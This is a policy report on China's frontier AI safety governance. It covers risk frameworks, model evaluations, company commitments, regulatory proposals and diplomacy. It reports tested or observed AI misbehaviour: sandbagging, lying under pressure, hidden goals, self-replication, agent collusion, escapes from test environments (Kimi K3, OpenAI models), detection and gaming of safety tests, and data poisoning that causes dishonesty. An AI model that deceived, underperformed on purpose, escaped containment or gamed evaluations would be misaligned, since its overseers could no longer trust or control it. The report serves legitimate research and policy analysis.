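In July 2025 Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework for developers to adopt. It is separate from TC260's similarly named framework.

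A *red line* marks an unacceptable outcome, such as a model making it easier to acquire and spread harmful biological agents. A *yellow line* is an early warning that marks a specific threat scenario that could lead to such an outcome. To draw the lines, assessors consider where people will use the model and who oversees it, who or what might cause harm (including the model itself), and what capabilities the model would need.

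A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and its developer can release it and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone the developer needs stronger safeguards and tighter control over who uses the model. In the red zone it should suspend development or release until it has reduced the risk. This is risk management in almost every respect, because each grade of risk leads to a particular step, but no company has to use the framework.

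The laboratory also follows the "AI-45° Law", a principle rather than a statute. It says developers should improve safety as fast as capability, staying on the diagonal of a graph of the two. This is hard to apply because capability and safety have no common unit, so changing the scale of one axis can make a company's path look steeper or flatter. The "Law" is therefore closer to safety and ethics language than the red and yellow lines are.

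For Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), researchers tested 18 models, eight of them from DeepSeek and Alibaba and the rest from American and European companies. They put none in the red zone:

| Risk | What the researchers tested | Result, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Hacking puzzles and attacks without human help | No model crossed the yellow line |
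| Biological and chemical weapons | Correcting laboratory protocols, hazardous knowledge, refusals | Most models might be in the yellow zone |
| Persuasion | Changing opinions through dialogue | Most models in the yellow zone |
| Deception | Lying under pressure, deliberately doing badly on tests | Mostly green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate | No model crossed the yellow line |
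| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without supervision | Mostly green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Groups of agents committing fraud | No zone assigned |

The result on weapons is the least satisfying, because the researchers could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line. They said a firmer answer would need more detailed work on how an attack might happen. They also found that newer models tended to score lower on safety for cyberattack, persuasion and collusion.

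*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the laboratory's tests in February with 13 newer models, including eight from six Chinese companies but none from DeepSeek. It revised five of the seven areas but not biological and chemical risks, so it left the most serious question from 2025 open.

Their results on loss of control are more worrying. Training a model on data that was only 1–5% flawed could make it dishonest on unrelated subjects. The national standard's checks on training data cover illegal and harmful content, not this kind of flaw, so a model whose data passes them could still be dishonest. Liu and colleagues also found that agents could pick up unsafe habits as they added to their own memory and tools, and that reminding them to be safe gave only superficial protection.

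### Tests by CAICT and Concordia AI

CAICT has concentrated on cyberattacks. For its November 2025 report on AI safety, it tested 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, and rated two as high risk. One of its concerns was how often a person without professional skills could get complete attack code from a model. According to AI Safety in China, most of the models lacked sufficient safeguards against this kind of misuse, so a model that wasn't rated high risk wasn't necessarily safe.

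CAICT opened a new round of AI safety evaluations in 2026. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), companies register their models, CAICT tests them in June and July, and it then issues certificates and publicises the results. A certificate gives companies a commercial reason to take part, but those that expect to fail can stay away, so the pass rate will probably make the industry look safer than it is.

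Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform is better suited to showing change, because it tests models from many companies repeatedly. It gives each model a Risk Index for cyberattack, biological risk, chemical risk and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, on the first version of the platform, reported how much the highest index so far had risen over a year:

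- 31% for cyberattack
- 38% for biological risk
- 17% for chemical risk
- 50% for loss of control

These figures track the riskiest model released to date, so they cannot fall. They show that the worst case got worse, but not that the typical model became riskier. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk throughout, while the risk from DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models spiked early and then declined somewhat.

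Concordia AI's report on the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. This is roughly what one would expect from a regulatory system that makes companies train models to refuse harmful requests but doesn't make them check what a model does on its own.

Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. By 12 August, AI Safety in China had reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. A new version of the platform can change an index even if the models stay the same, so the threshold crossing is probably the more important result.

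Five days before the launch, Concordia AI released *State of AI Safety in China (2026)*, the latest edition of its survey of the field. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. The increase is encouraging, but two single months are weak evidence of a trend. Most of the research groups are at universities, so more papers don't necessarily mean that companies use the methods in them.

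### Kimi K3

The British and American government institutes UK AISI and CAISI have tested one Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, in some detail. They published the results in July 2026 as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. Another test used 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, which the best models achieved on about 20 of the flaws.

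Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the numbers compare skill and don't show whose safeguards are better. The simulated network also had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way in.

Thorbecke reports that Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, has wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to face the kind of risk that American companies debate. The joint study partly supports Xu, since Kimi K3 was clearly behind. But a model that can sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network is already dangerous, especially when anyone can download it.

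There is also some evidence that Kimi K3 can escape from a test. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the American company Frontier Security said in August 2026 that the model had escaped from a test environment the company had set up with free software from the UK institute. The institute, which took no part in the test, blamed Frontier's configuration.

TC260 has warned that even a well-built test is less informative to regulators if the model recognises it as a test. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never detecting tests to detecting them nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that the situation was probably fictional.

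### What companies promise and what they publish

Chinese developers made their strongest promise alongside foreign companies. Zhipu (now Z.AI), MiniMax and 01.AI were among 20 companies that signed safety commitments connected with the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to publish a safety framework, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds. By December 2025, none of the three Chinese companies had published a framework, and neither had five of the other signatories.

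In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed the AI Safety Commitments of China's state-backed AI Industry Alliance. They promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards, including by "red teaming", in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Five more companies joined in July 2025, when an updated version added a promise to assess the abuse of AI "in frontier fields". That phrase could cover weapons, but it is vague. Neither version, as Zhang and colleagues describe them, includes the Seoul promise to stop.

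Companies publish very little about whether they keep these promises. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but did not release the results. Concordia AI found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. The research firm SemiAnalysis later made a much larger count, reported in China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It covered 857 releases by nine leading Chinese companies from 2021 to mid-September 2026:

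| | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| With a published safety result for that model | 31 | 3.6% |
| With such a result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| With no safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

Outsiders could see a safety result before launch for only nine models in almost six years, too few for anyone to check whether the industry keeps its commitments. The companies may have run tests in private, and many of the 857 releases were presumably small models or minor variants, for which a full safety report would be excessive. We would need the same count for American companies to judge how unusual the Chinese figure is.

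Some companies changed their practice in 2026. Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages because of its possible dangerous uses. Vetted security partners tested it first, other users then got access through Z.AI's own servers, and the company published the weights only after it finished its safety evaluations. By late October, AI Safety in China had also reported on a new safety department at ByteDance and on measures to curb Kimi's use in cyberattacks. Z.AI's staged release is especially good evidence of this change, because delay puts a company at a disadvantage in a very competitive market.

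### Rules for models that nobody can recall

Z.AI and Concordia AI turned this approach into general advice in November 2026. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends a lower danger threshold for open models than for closed ones, because a developer can't recall weights once people have downloaded them, see who is using the model or block a malicious user. A capability that is tolerable behind a company's own controls might therefore be too dangerous to release.

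They keep the three zones, but in the yellow zone a developer would limit access to vetted users or release the model in stages, instead of releasing the weights with extra safeguards. If a released model turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer can only warn others and help them defend themselves.

They also want developers to retrain the model to remove its safeguards, as an attacker could, and then measure what it can do. Their reason is that safeguards are easy to remove. In research they cite, retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples brought back dangerous knowledge that developers thought they had made a model forget.

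Removing dangerous material before training seems to work much better. TC260 has recommended this since 2024. Tse and colleagues call it one of the most durable defences available, though it does not protect against dangerous information that a model looks up later.

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks, saying there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse, and promise to add it if such evidence appears. This isn't very convincing. If a closed model starts to copy itself or resist instructions, its developer can shut down the servers. With an open model, the developer would have to persuade everyone who runs a copy to do the same. Their own argument about recall applies at least as strongly to misbehaving models as to misuse by people.

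Another weakness is that Concordia AI fills several roles. It co-writes frameworks with the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Z.AI, tests Chinese companies' models, and publishes the best-known reports on China's progress in AI safety. Its work looks careful, and few other organisations in China do it. But a mature system would have more testers that don't help write the frameworks, and at least one with the legal power to make companies submit a model for testing.

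### CnAISDA has experts but no inspectors

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces it to a small group of Chinese scientists who began to worry about advanced AI in the late 2010s. The 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain made the subject more respectable, and the first foreign safety institutes gave the group something to match. The group launched CnAISDA in February 2025, alongside the AI summit in Paris.

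CnAISDA's Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI development and safety research network". It puts development before safety, the reverse of the English name, and "network" describes the body more accurately than "association". CnAISDA brings together universities such as Tsinghua, government-backed laboratories such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and research bodies under the industry ministry. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs.

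The China Center for Information Industry Development, a body under the industry ministry, is a surprising member because it previously had little role in international AI policy. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, or represent industry's interests in a group with many people concerned with safety.

CnAISDA mainly represents China in discussions abroad and advises the government. As of mid-2025, it had no power to impose requirements on developers and did not test models itself, although members including CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory did. Its leaders say the government supports it, a claim Singer and colleagues find credible, but its exact relationship to the state is unclear.

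CnAISDA has still had some effect within China. In July 2025 it hosted the World AI Conference's first plenary session on AI safety, where the industry alliance's updated commitments appeared. AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* reports that the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned at the session about the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. CnAISDA can draw attention to a danger and collect signatures for commitments, but it can't enforce them.

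### Frontier safety policies in the emergency system

Zhang and colleagues think China could supply the missing enforcement through its existing emergency response system. In February 2025 the Party and the State Council listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases in the National Emergency Response Plan. China's Emergency Response Law divides the handling of any disaster into four phases, and TC260 used the same phases in its voluntary guidelines for generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, but mention frontier risks only briefly, as AI Safety in China noted.

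Zhang and colleagues would add frontier safety policies, in which a developer says in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for, what result would cross a threshold, and what it will do then. For example, a company might promise not to release a model publicly if the model gives untrained people substantial help with a pathogen. Zhang and colleagues compare these policies to a building code that prevents fires, rather than a fire escape.

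| Phase | What China already has | What the proposal adds |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Filing and content tests | Thresholds for dangerous abilities, with safeguards for each |
| Monitoring and early warning | Voluntary advice on monitoring inputs and outputs | Regular tests for those abilities; cloud companies watch for models that copy themselves |
| Response and rescue | A duty to stop and report illegal content | Limits on access to a dangerous model, including inside the company |
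| Recovery and reconstruction | Voluntary reviews after incidents | Investigations that don't seek to assign blame; drills based on past incidents |

The easiest change would be for TC260 to amend the national standard, adding a frontier safety policy to the documents a company must keep and dangerous-capability tests to the assessment the company must pass. Zhang and colleagues suggest the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests as a starting point. Regulators could let each company choose its own thresholds, as California does, or set common ones, which would make it harder for a company to choose a threshold it expects never to reach. The standard would still be formally voluntary, but the CAC could make the new tests a condition of filing.

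That would not be enough for loss of control, because the 2023 Interim Measures apply only to services open to the public. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a Chinese model could do the same months before its developer filed anything. The CAC and its partner agencies would need to change the Measures, or write a new rule, so that duties begin when a company trains or tests a sufficiently capable model. They would also need to extend incident reporting to cover dangerous behaviour, such as an escape from a test environment, as well as illegal content.

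Those changes probably wouldn't require a general AI law. A power to make a private company stop training a model is a bigger step, and would be safer in a law that specifies who may use it and when. Zhou Hui's proposed "safety valve" is one version of such a power. Regulators acted quickly in a narrower case in March 2026, when they restricted the AI agent OpenClaw at state-owned companies and government agencies over data security concerns. The national cyber-emergency centre warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete important data. But the state was deciding what its own organisations could use, which is much easier than stopping a private developer.

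Legal force matters because companies can weaken even their own detailed policies. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, saying that one company could not solve the problem alone. Zhang and colleagues cite this as a reason to put such promises into law.

They also acknowledge that their proposal would work best against predictable, measurable dangers, and that companies checking themselves might hide bad results. Open models add a harder problem, especially in the third phase. A regulator can order Moonshot to take Kimi off its servers and Chinese cloud companies to stop running it, but could not remove copies abroad. For the models that Chinese companies give away, most of the protection therefore has to come before release.

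## Why has the language changed, and does it express real concern?

Chinese officials now describe loss of control in some detail, yet no binding rule requires developers to test for it. People who think the officials are worried and people who think they are posturing can both cite that gap. The reason the language changed matters because the rival explanations predict different things about what officials will do next.

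### Carnegie's cycle of control and growth

Singer and Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment think Chinese AI policy moves in a cycle. When leaders believe China is behind in technology, they use AI to drive growth and go easier on companies. When they feel strong, they tighten political control. Singer and Sheehan divide the years since 2017 into four eras:

| Era | Leaders' view of Chinese AI | Economy | Lead agency | Policy |
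|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go-Go, 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Science ministry (MOST) | Heavy investment, little regulation |
| Crackdown, 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the US or ahead in some areas | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 | CAC | Rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media |
| Catch-Up, late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022 | CAC and the planning agency (NDRC) | A softened rule on generative AI |
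| Crossroads, from early 2025 | Confident again, after DeepSeek-R1 | Weak | Not yet clear | Labelling rules, and a push to spread AI |

During the Crackdown Era, Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and leaders thought the industry could survive harsh regulation. Regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and stopped the share sale of its affiliate Ant Group. Then ChatGPT appeared, American chip controls seemed to threaten the whole industry, and youth unemployment reached 21.3%. The title of one Zhang Linghan article from this period, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", sums up the new mood.

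Singer and Sheehan add that regulators may have come to see chatbots as less dangerous than social media, because a chatbot's forbidden answer about Taiwan reaches one user while a viral post can reach millions.

The cycle explains the strictness of the rules better than it explains their vocabulary. The rise of the CAC explains part of the move from principles to procedures, but MOST's committee published its longest ethics text, the 2021 norms, in the middle of the Crackdown Era.

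Four eras are also very few to build a theory on. Singer and Sheehan say that technological confidence and economic growth moved together until 2025, which would make it hard to tell which drives policy. But by their own figures, growth was healthy in the Go-Go Era while China thought it was behind, and regulation stayed light, so confidence probably matters more. The 2026 rules on companion chatbots and ethics review also support this, if the economy was still weak when officials issued them. Singer and Sheehan are more cautious and expect tighter control mainly if the economy improves.

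### Control against speed

*Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), by the American think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, describes a constant tension between priorities rather than a cycle. It argues that Americans weigh safety against speed, asking how fast AI should advance given people's ability to test and secure it, while Chinese officials mostly weigh control against speed. These officials worry that AI will weaken the Party's command over information, data and social order, but they also want the whole economy to adopt it quickly. The "AI+" policy aims for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

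SCSP says the Ministry of State Security and the CAC favour control, while the NDRC and the industry ministry favour speed. Local officials also push for speed because they want to show results. SCSP admits that the camps overlap, since the industry ministry co-signed the labelling rules. A smaller group, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and some academics, worries about frontier AI but has much less power than either camp. The army, which made "intelligentized" warfare a formal goal in 2019, shows little sign of wanting restraint.

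If this is right, we would expect officials to police AI output while promoting AI use, and to accept frontier safety measures only when these threaten neither aim. We would also expect developers to fear a politically unacceptable answer more than a dangerous capability. The binding rules fit these predictions fairly well.

It fits the CAC's recent output less well. TC260, which the CAC guides, wrote the most detailed official account of models that resist shutdown, a subject that has little to do with what citizens read. Perhaps worry about frontier AI has spread to the control camp, or perhaps "control" now covers machines as well as people.

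### Incidents, experts and global rules

A simpler explanation is that AI changed and officials noticed. In an interview for *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Sheehan said that Americans fit every event into a story about approaching AGI, while China "evaluates new pieces of evidence without the conclusion in mind". On this view, Chinese texts should express more alarm after incidents. TC260's third Framework fits this pattern, since it described real escapes from test environments. But TC260 had already written in 2024 about AI seizing control, so incidents can't fully explain the change.

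The 2024 passage is easier to explain as the result of expert influence, such as that of the scientists to whom Singer and colleagues traced CnAISDA. If experts shape official language, new ideas should appear in technical documents before Party texts. TC260's warning about self-accelerating AI did come before *Qiushi*'s essay, though both may have drawn on the same foreign research.

Other observers stress geopolitics. Around the time of the Third Plenum in 2024, an interviewee told China Media Project that leaders had stopped treating AI governance mainly as a matter of public opinion, which they could leave to the CAC, and now saw it as a question of national power. A government with that view would write about global risks partly to gain a say in global rules. It would therefore probably use its texts to promote Chinese-led institutions and list foreign restrictions among the dangers.

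TC260's Framework 3.0 calls the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed, an "authoritative" platform for cooperation. It also lists export controls by "certain countries" as a supply-chain risk. *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) describes how Chinese leaders have long relied on science to rescue the country from foreign aggression and internal collapse. That history would make outside limits on technology look like an old threat.

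### What parents and advertisers want

In *State, Society, and Market*, Chen and Xu object to all readings that start from the Party's survival. They argue that foreign scholars attribute everything China does to authoritarian motives and ignore whatever doesn't fit.

Chen and Xu's strongest example is the protection of children. China began limiting the time that minors spend on online games in 2005, then extended the approach to short videos and generative AI. The April 2023 draft rule on generative AI required measures against addiction for all users, but the final version required them only for minors. ByteDance, which owns the video app Douyin, went further in 2021 and limited verified users under 14 to 40 minutes a day. Parents wanted such limits, and Chen and Xu point out that a 12-year-old's screen time does not threaten the regime.

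Chen and Xu also describe a popular video blogger who claimed in February 2024 to have found a Chinese pupil's lost homework in a Paris restaurant, but the pupil didn't exist. The police penalised the blogger for spreading rumours, but the blogger lost much more when platforms permanently closed accounts that earned an estimated 20 million yuan or more a year (about $2.7 million). They see a commercial motive for the closures, because advertisers don't want their products next to a fake.

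If this account is right, rules should follow public complaints and business interests. It explains the 2026 rule on companion chatbots fairly well but the language on loss of control much less well, since few parents or advertisers are likely to have asked for that language.

Wang accepts that officials respond to some social worries, but says they do so from the top down and on their own terms. Lao Dongyan, a law professor who had criticised facial recognition in Beijing's subway, later warned about big-data surveillance and a national online identity system. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account.

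The two sides disagree less than it seems, because both would expect limits on children's screen time. A better test is whether the public can make the state give up something it wants, and Lao's case suggests it cannot. Companies and scholars did get the state to soften the 2023 rule, but leaders were worried about growth at the time and may have welcomed the advice.

### The September 2026 dispute over slowing AI

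On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow the development of frontier models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the essay Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chip-making equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China.

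Two days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering" and confrontation would only disrupt global AI governance. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) presented his remarks as a response to the call for a slowdown and did not mention the chips. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) presented them as a response to the call to curb China's AI development.

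The state-backed newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Its editorial also argued that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

TC260 released Framework 3.0, with its warning about self-accelerating AI, on the same day as Guo's remarks. Xinhua reported that TC260 released it publicly, at the opening ceremony of China's cybersecurity week, although The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) describes this as "quietly releasing" a framework while rejecting the American plan. This was also an annual release, so the drafters must have finished most of it before Amodei published anything.

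The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because in Xinhua's account Guo didn't deny that AI is dangerous, and the Global Times used the danger as an argument for including China. Both were rejecting a plan from American companies, one of which wanted to cut off China's chips. The Chinese government would probably have rejected that plan whether it was terrified of AI or didn't care about it, so the rejection is very weak evidence of what Chinese leaders think about the risk.

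Geopolitics best explains the rejection. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told The News International that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms, because it sees AI as a "core sovereignty capability". However, the charge of containment can fit almost any American position on AI. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted Chinese experts who said that Americans who want to slow AI and those who refuse to stop it share the aim of containing China.

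SCSP's account explains well why China would refuse to slow down while also adding a new framework. The refusal protects speed, the framework adds control, and TC260 still makes innovation the first priority. Carnegie's cycle also fits, since a confident government would reject foreign limits and add its own. But confidence now favors stricter rules while growth favors looser ones, so a much softer framework would have fitted the cycle equally well. New incidents and expert advice explain the technical passages on escape and deception, but they don't explain the diplomats' position.

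Chen and Xu's approach does little to clarify the dispute, but it is a reminder that distrust of American companies isn't limited to officials. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu wrote that he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the most advanced AI openly and cheaply. He also expects AI to overtake him at his speciality, but keeps working because other companies would build it anyway.

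Different institutions seem to have acted for different reasons that week. Diplomats and state media defended China's position against the United States, while a technical committee wrote down what its experts had learned.

### Cheap and costly evidence of concern

Speeches about AI risk are easy to give, so even an unconcerned government may give them. Delaying a model, paying safety staff or punishing a company is much harder. How strongly any of these actions indicates real concern depends on how much more likely concerned leaders are to take it than unconcerned ones.

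Suppose that a concerned government would give speeches on AI risk 95% of the time and an unconcerned one 80% of the time, because such speeches are good diplomacy. These figures are invented. A reader who starts at 50% should then become only slightly more confident that the concern is real:

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) = 54%

Suppose a concerned government would order a company to delay a risky model 30% of the time, and an unconcerned one 3% of the time. One such order should raise the same reader's confidence that the government is concerned from 50% to 91%. If no order came, that confidence should fall only to 42%, since even a concerned government would not give one 70% of the time. The lack of such action is a reason for doubt, but not a very strong one.

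| Kind of evidence | What has happened | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches and essays | Warnings from Xi, ministers and Party journals | Officials may discuss the risk openly |
| Delayed releases | Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages; a possible delay to DeepSeek-R2 came from a lack of chips | Real caution at one company |
| Staff and budgets | CnAISDA had neither dedicated staff nor its own budget in 2025 | Low priority for the state at that time |
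| Tests | The Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes results; DeepSeek reportedly tests but doesn't publish | Real work, mostly voluntary |
| Enforcement | The CAC acted against more than 14,000 AI products in 2026 | Strong concern about content and filing |

The entry on CnAISDA comes from AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, which Singer and colleagues based on their longer study, so the two are not independent evidence. Singer and colleagues also note that DeepSeek was not among the Chinese companies that renewed their safety commitments in 2025. However, they consider the Shanghai laboratory's tests a significant step, and an NDRC official has publicly confirmed that the government backs CnAISDA.

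Restrictions that burden AI companies are evidence of concern about AI risk only if they are meant to reduce that risk. Some DeepSeek employees have reportedly handed over their passports, and provincial officials reportedly screen investors before they may meet the company's leaders. These restrictions are a heavy burden on one of China's best AI companies, but they protect secrets and talent and do nothing to stop a model from escaping.

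Low spending on frontier safety can also be compatible with sincere beliefs. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and arresting those responsible. Officials who trust that plan would see less need for tests, although the plan wouldn't stop copies of a Chinese model running abroad. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers and think they can "piggyback" on American work on alignment and security. Relying on that work would save them money whether or not they were worried about the risks.

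In climate policy, China has acted on a concern despite the expense. Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, argues that energy security can't explain why China is working so hard to move away from coal, which it has in abundance. He concludes that Chinese policymakers really believe in climate change, and that AI safety must likewise become a domestic priority instead of a foreign demand. The comparison is useful but probably too optimistic, because clean technology gave China a huge export industry, while delaying a frontier model would mostly help its competitors.

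The pressure on companies to take safety seriously may be growing. Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that safety was becoming harder for China's AI industry to treat as a sideshow. Official concern may soon be tested, because Chinese companies are openly pursuing the self-improvement that TC260 warned about. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". If regulators made either company report such a model, or hold it back until outsiders had tested it, that would be much better evidence of concern than another warning.

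## What has China proposed and agreed to internationally?

Since 2023 China has made many international proposals on AI but relatively few commitments. Most of the texts it has written or signed are declarations with no means of enforcement. The main exceptions are a treaty creating an organisation in Shanghai and some narrow understandings with the United States.

| Date | Text or step | Status | Main content |
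|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Chinese proposal | Equal rights to develop AI, testing by level of risk |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Joint declaration | Possible catastrophic harm from frontier AI |
| May 2024 | Statement with France | Joint declaration | Safe and trustworthy AI |
| July 2024 | UN resolution on capacity building | Non-binding resolution | Help for developing countries |
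| July 2024 | Shanghai Declaration | Conference statement | Development, safety and governance |
| November 2024 | Biden–Xi understanding | Political commitment | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons |
| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | Conference proposal | Shared testing, threat information, emergency response |
| July 2026 | Agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | Treaty, which China ratified in November | A permanent body in Shanghai |
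| September 2026 | US–China dialogue and incident channel | Political commitment | Regular talks and warnings |

### Declarations and plans, 2023 to 2025

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. It says that all countries, whatever their size or social system, should have equal rights to develop and use AI, and it opposes "exclusive groups" that hold others back. It also calls for testing based on levels of risk and for AI that stays under human control. China had included the idea of graded risk in its diplomacy since its 2021 position paper on military AI, but the Initiative still didn't say who would grade the risks.

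Two weeks later China signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit, in Britain. The 28 countries and the EU that signed it warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Chinese leaders were not using such strong language themselves at the time. The signatories promised only to study the risks together and develop their own policies, so signing required very little of China.

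The texts China proposed or agreed to in 2024 were mostly about access to AI and general principles. In May, China and France backed safe and trustworthy AI and agreed to attend each other's AI conferences. The non-binding Shanghai Declaration came out of the World AI Conference in July. That same month, the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus China's resolution on civilian AI, which asks richer countries to help poorer ones build the skills and infrastructure to use it. The resolution was the biggest diplomatic success of the three, with more than 140 co-sponsors, including the United States.

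The understanding with President Biden was narrower and probably more important. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a former member of the Biden administration says China at first gave American requests for AI talks "a cold shoulder", partly because of export controls. The interviewee says China became willing to talk after realising that the world expected the two most powerful countries to lead, and that talking had little downside.

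American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, while the science ministry, the planning agency (NDRC), the CAC and the industry ministry had supporting roles on the Chinese side. In Geopolitechs' view, China saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while the Americans saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk.

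In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is unusually specific for a diplomatic text on AI, because it rules out a particular act by two governments. But it doesn't cover AI that only advises the person who decides, such as a system that wrongly reports incoming missiles, and neither side can check what the other has built.

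The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 is the most detailed of China's multilateral proposals on safety. As AI Safety in China explains, it contains 13 proposals, and those on safety include:

- shared platforms for safety tests whose results countries would recognise from one another
- a global framework for sharing information about threats
- risk assessments, with countermeasures and emergency response
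- ways to trace misuse
- technical safety guidelines for open-source communities.

Most of this resembles the content of TC260 documents. However, the plan was issued in the name of the World AI Conference rather than the central government, and it names no government body to carry it out. The newsletter therefore described its practical effect as uncertain.

That same week in Shanghai, Chinese and foreign scientists, including Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, signed a "Shanghai Consensus" calling for red lines on AI behaviour that others could verify. It was stricter than the conference's plan, but it was not a government statement.

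### WAICO

Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation at the same conference in 2025. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed its founding agreement, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight more signatures at the end of July, from Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. By November the foreign ministry counted 38 founding members.

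China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement on 6 November, as reported in Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was the first country to do so. Xinhua quoted Guo as promising to advance WAICO's "operation as an entity" (实体化运行), which suggests that it was still more of an agreement than a working body.

The agreement describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and a "people-centered principle". It is supposed to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open source. WAICO's objectives include promoting safe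 and ethical AI, but none of these three functions involves testing dangerous models or investigating incidents.

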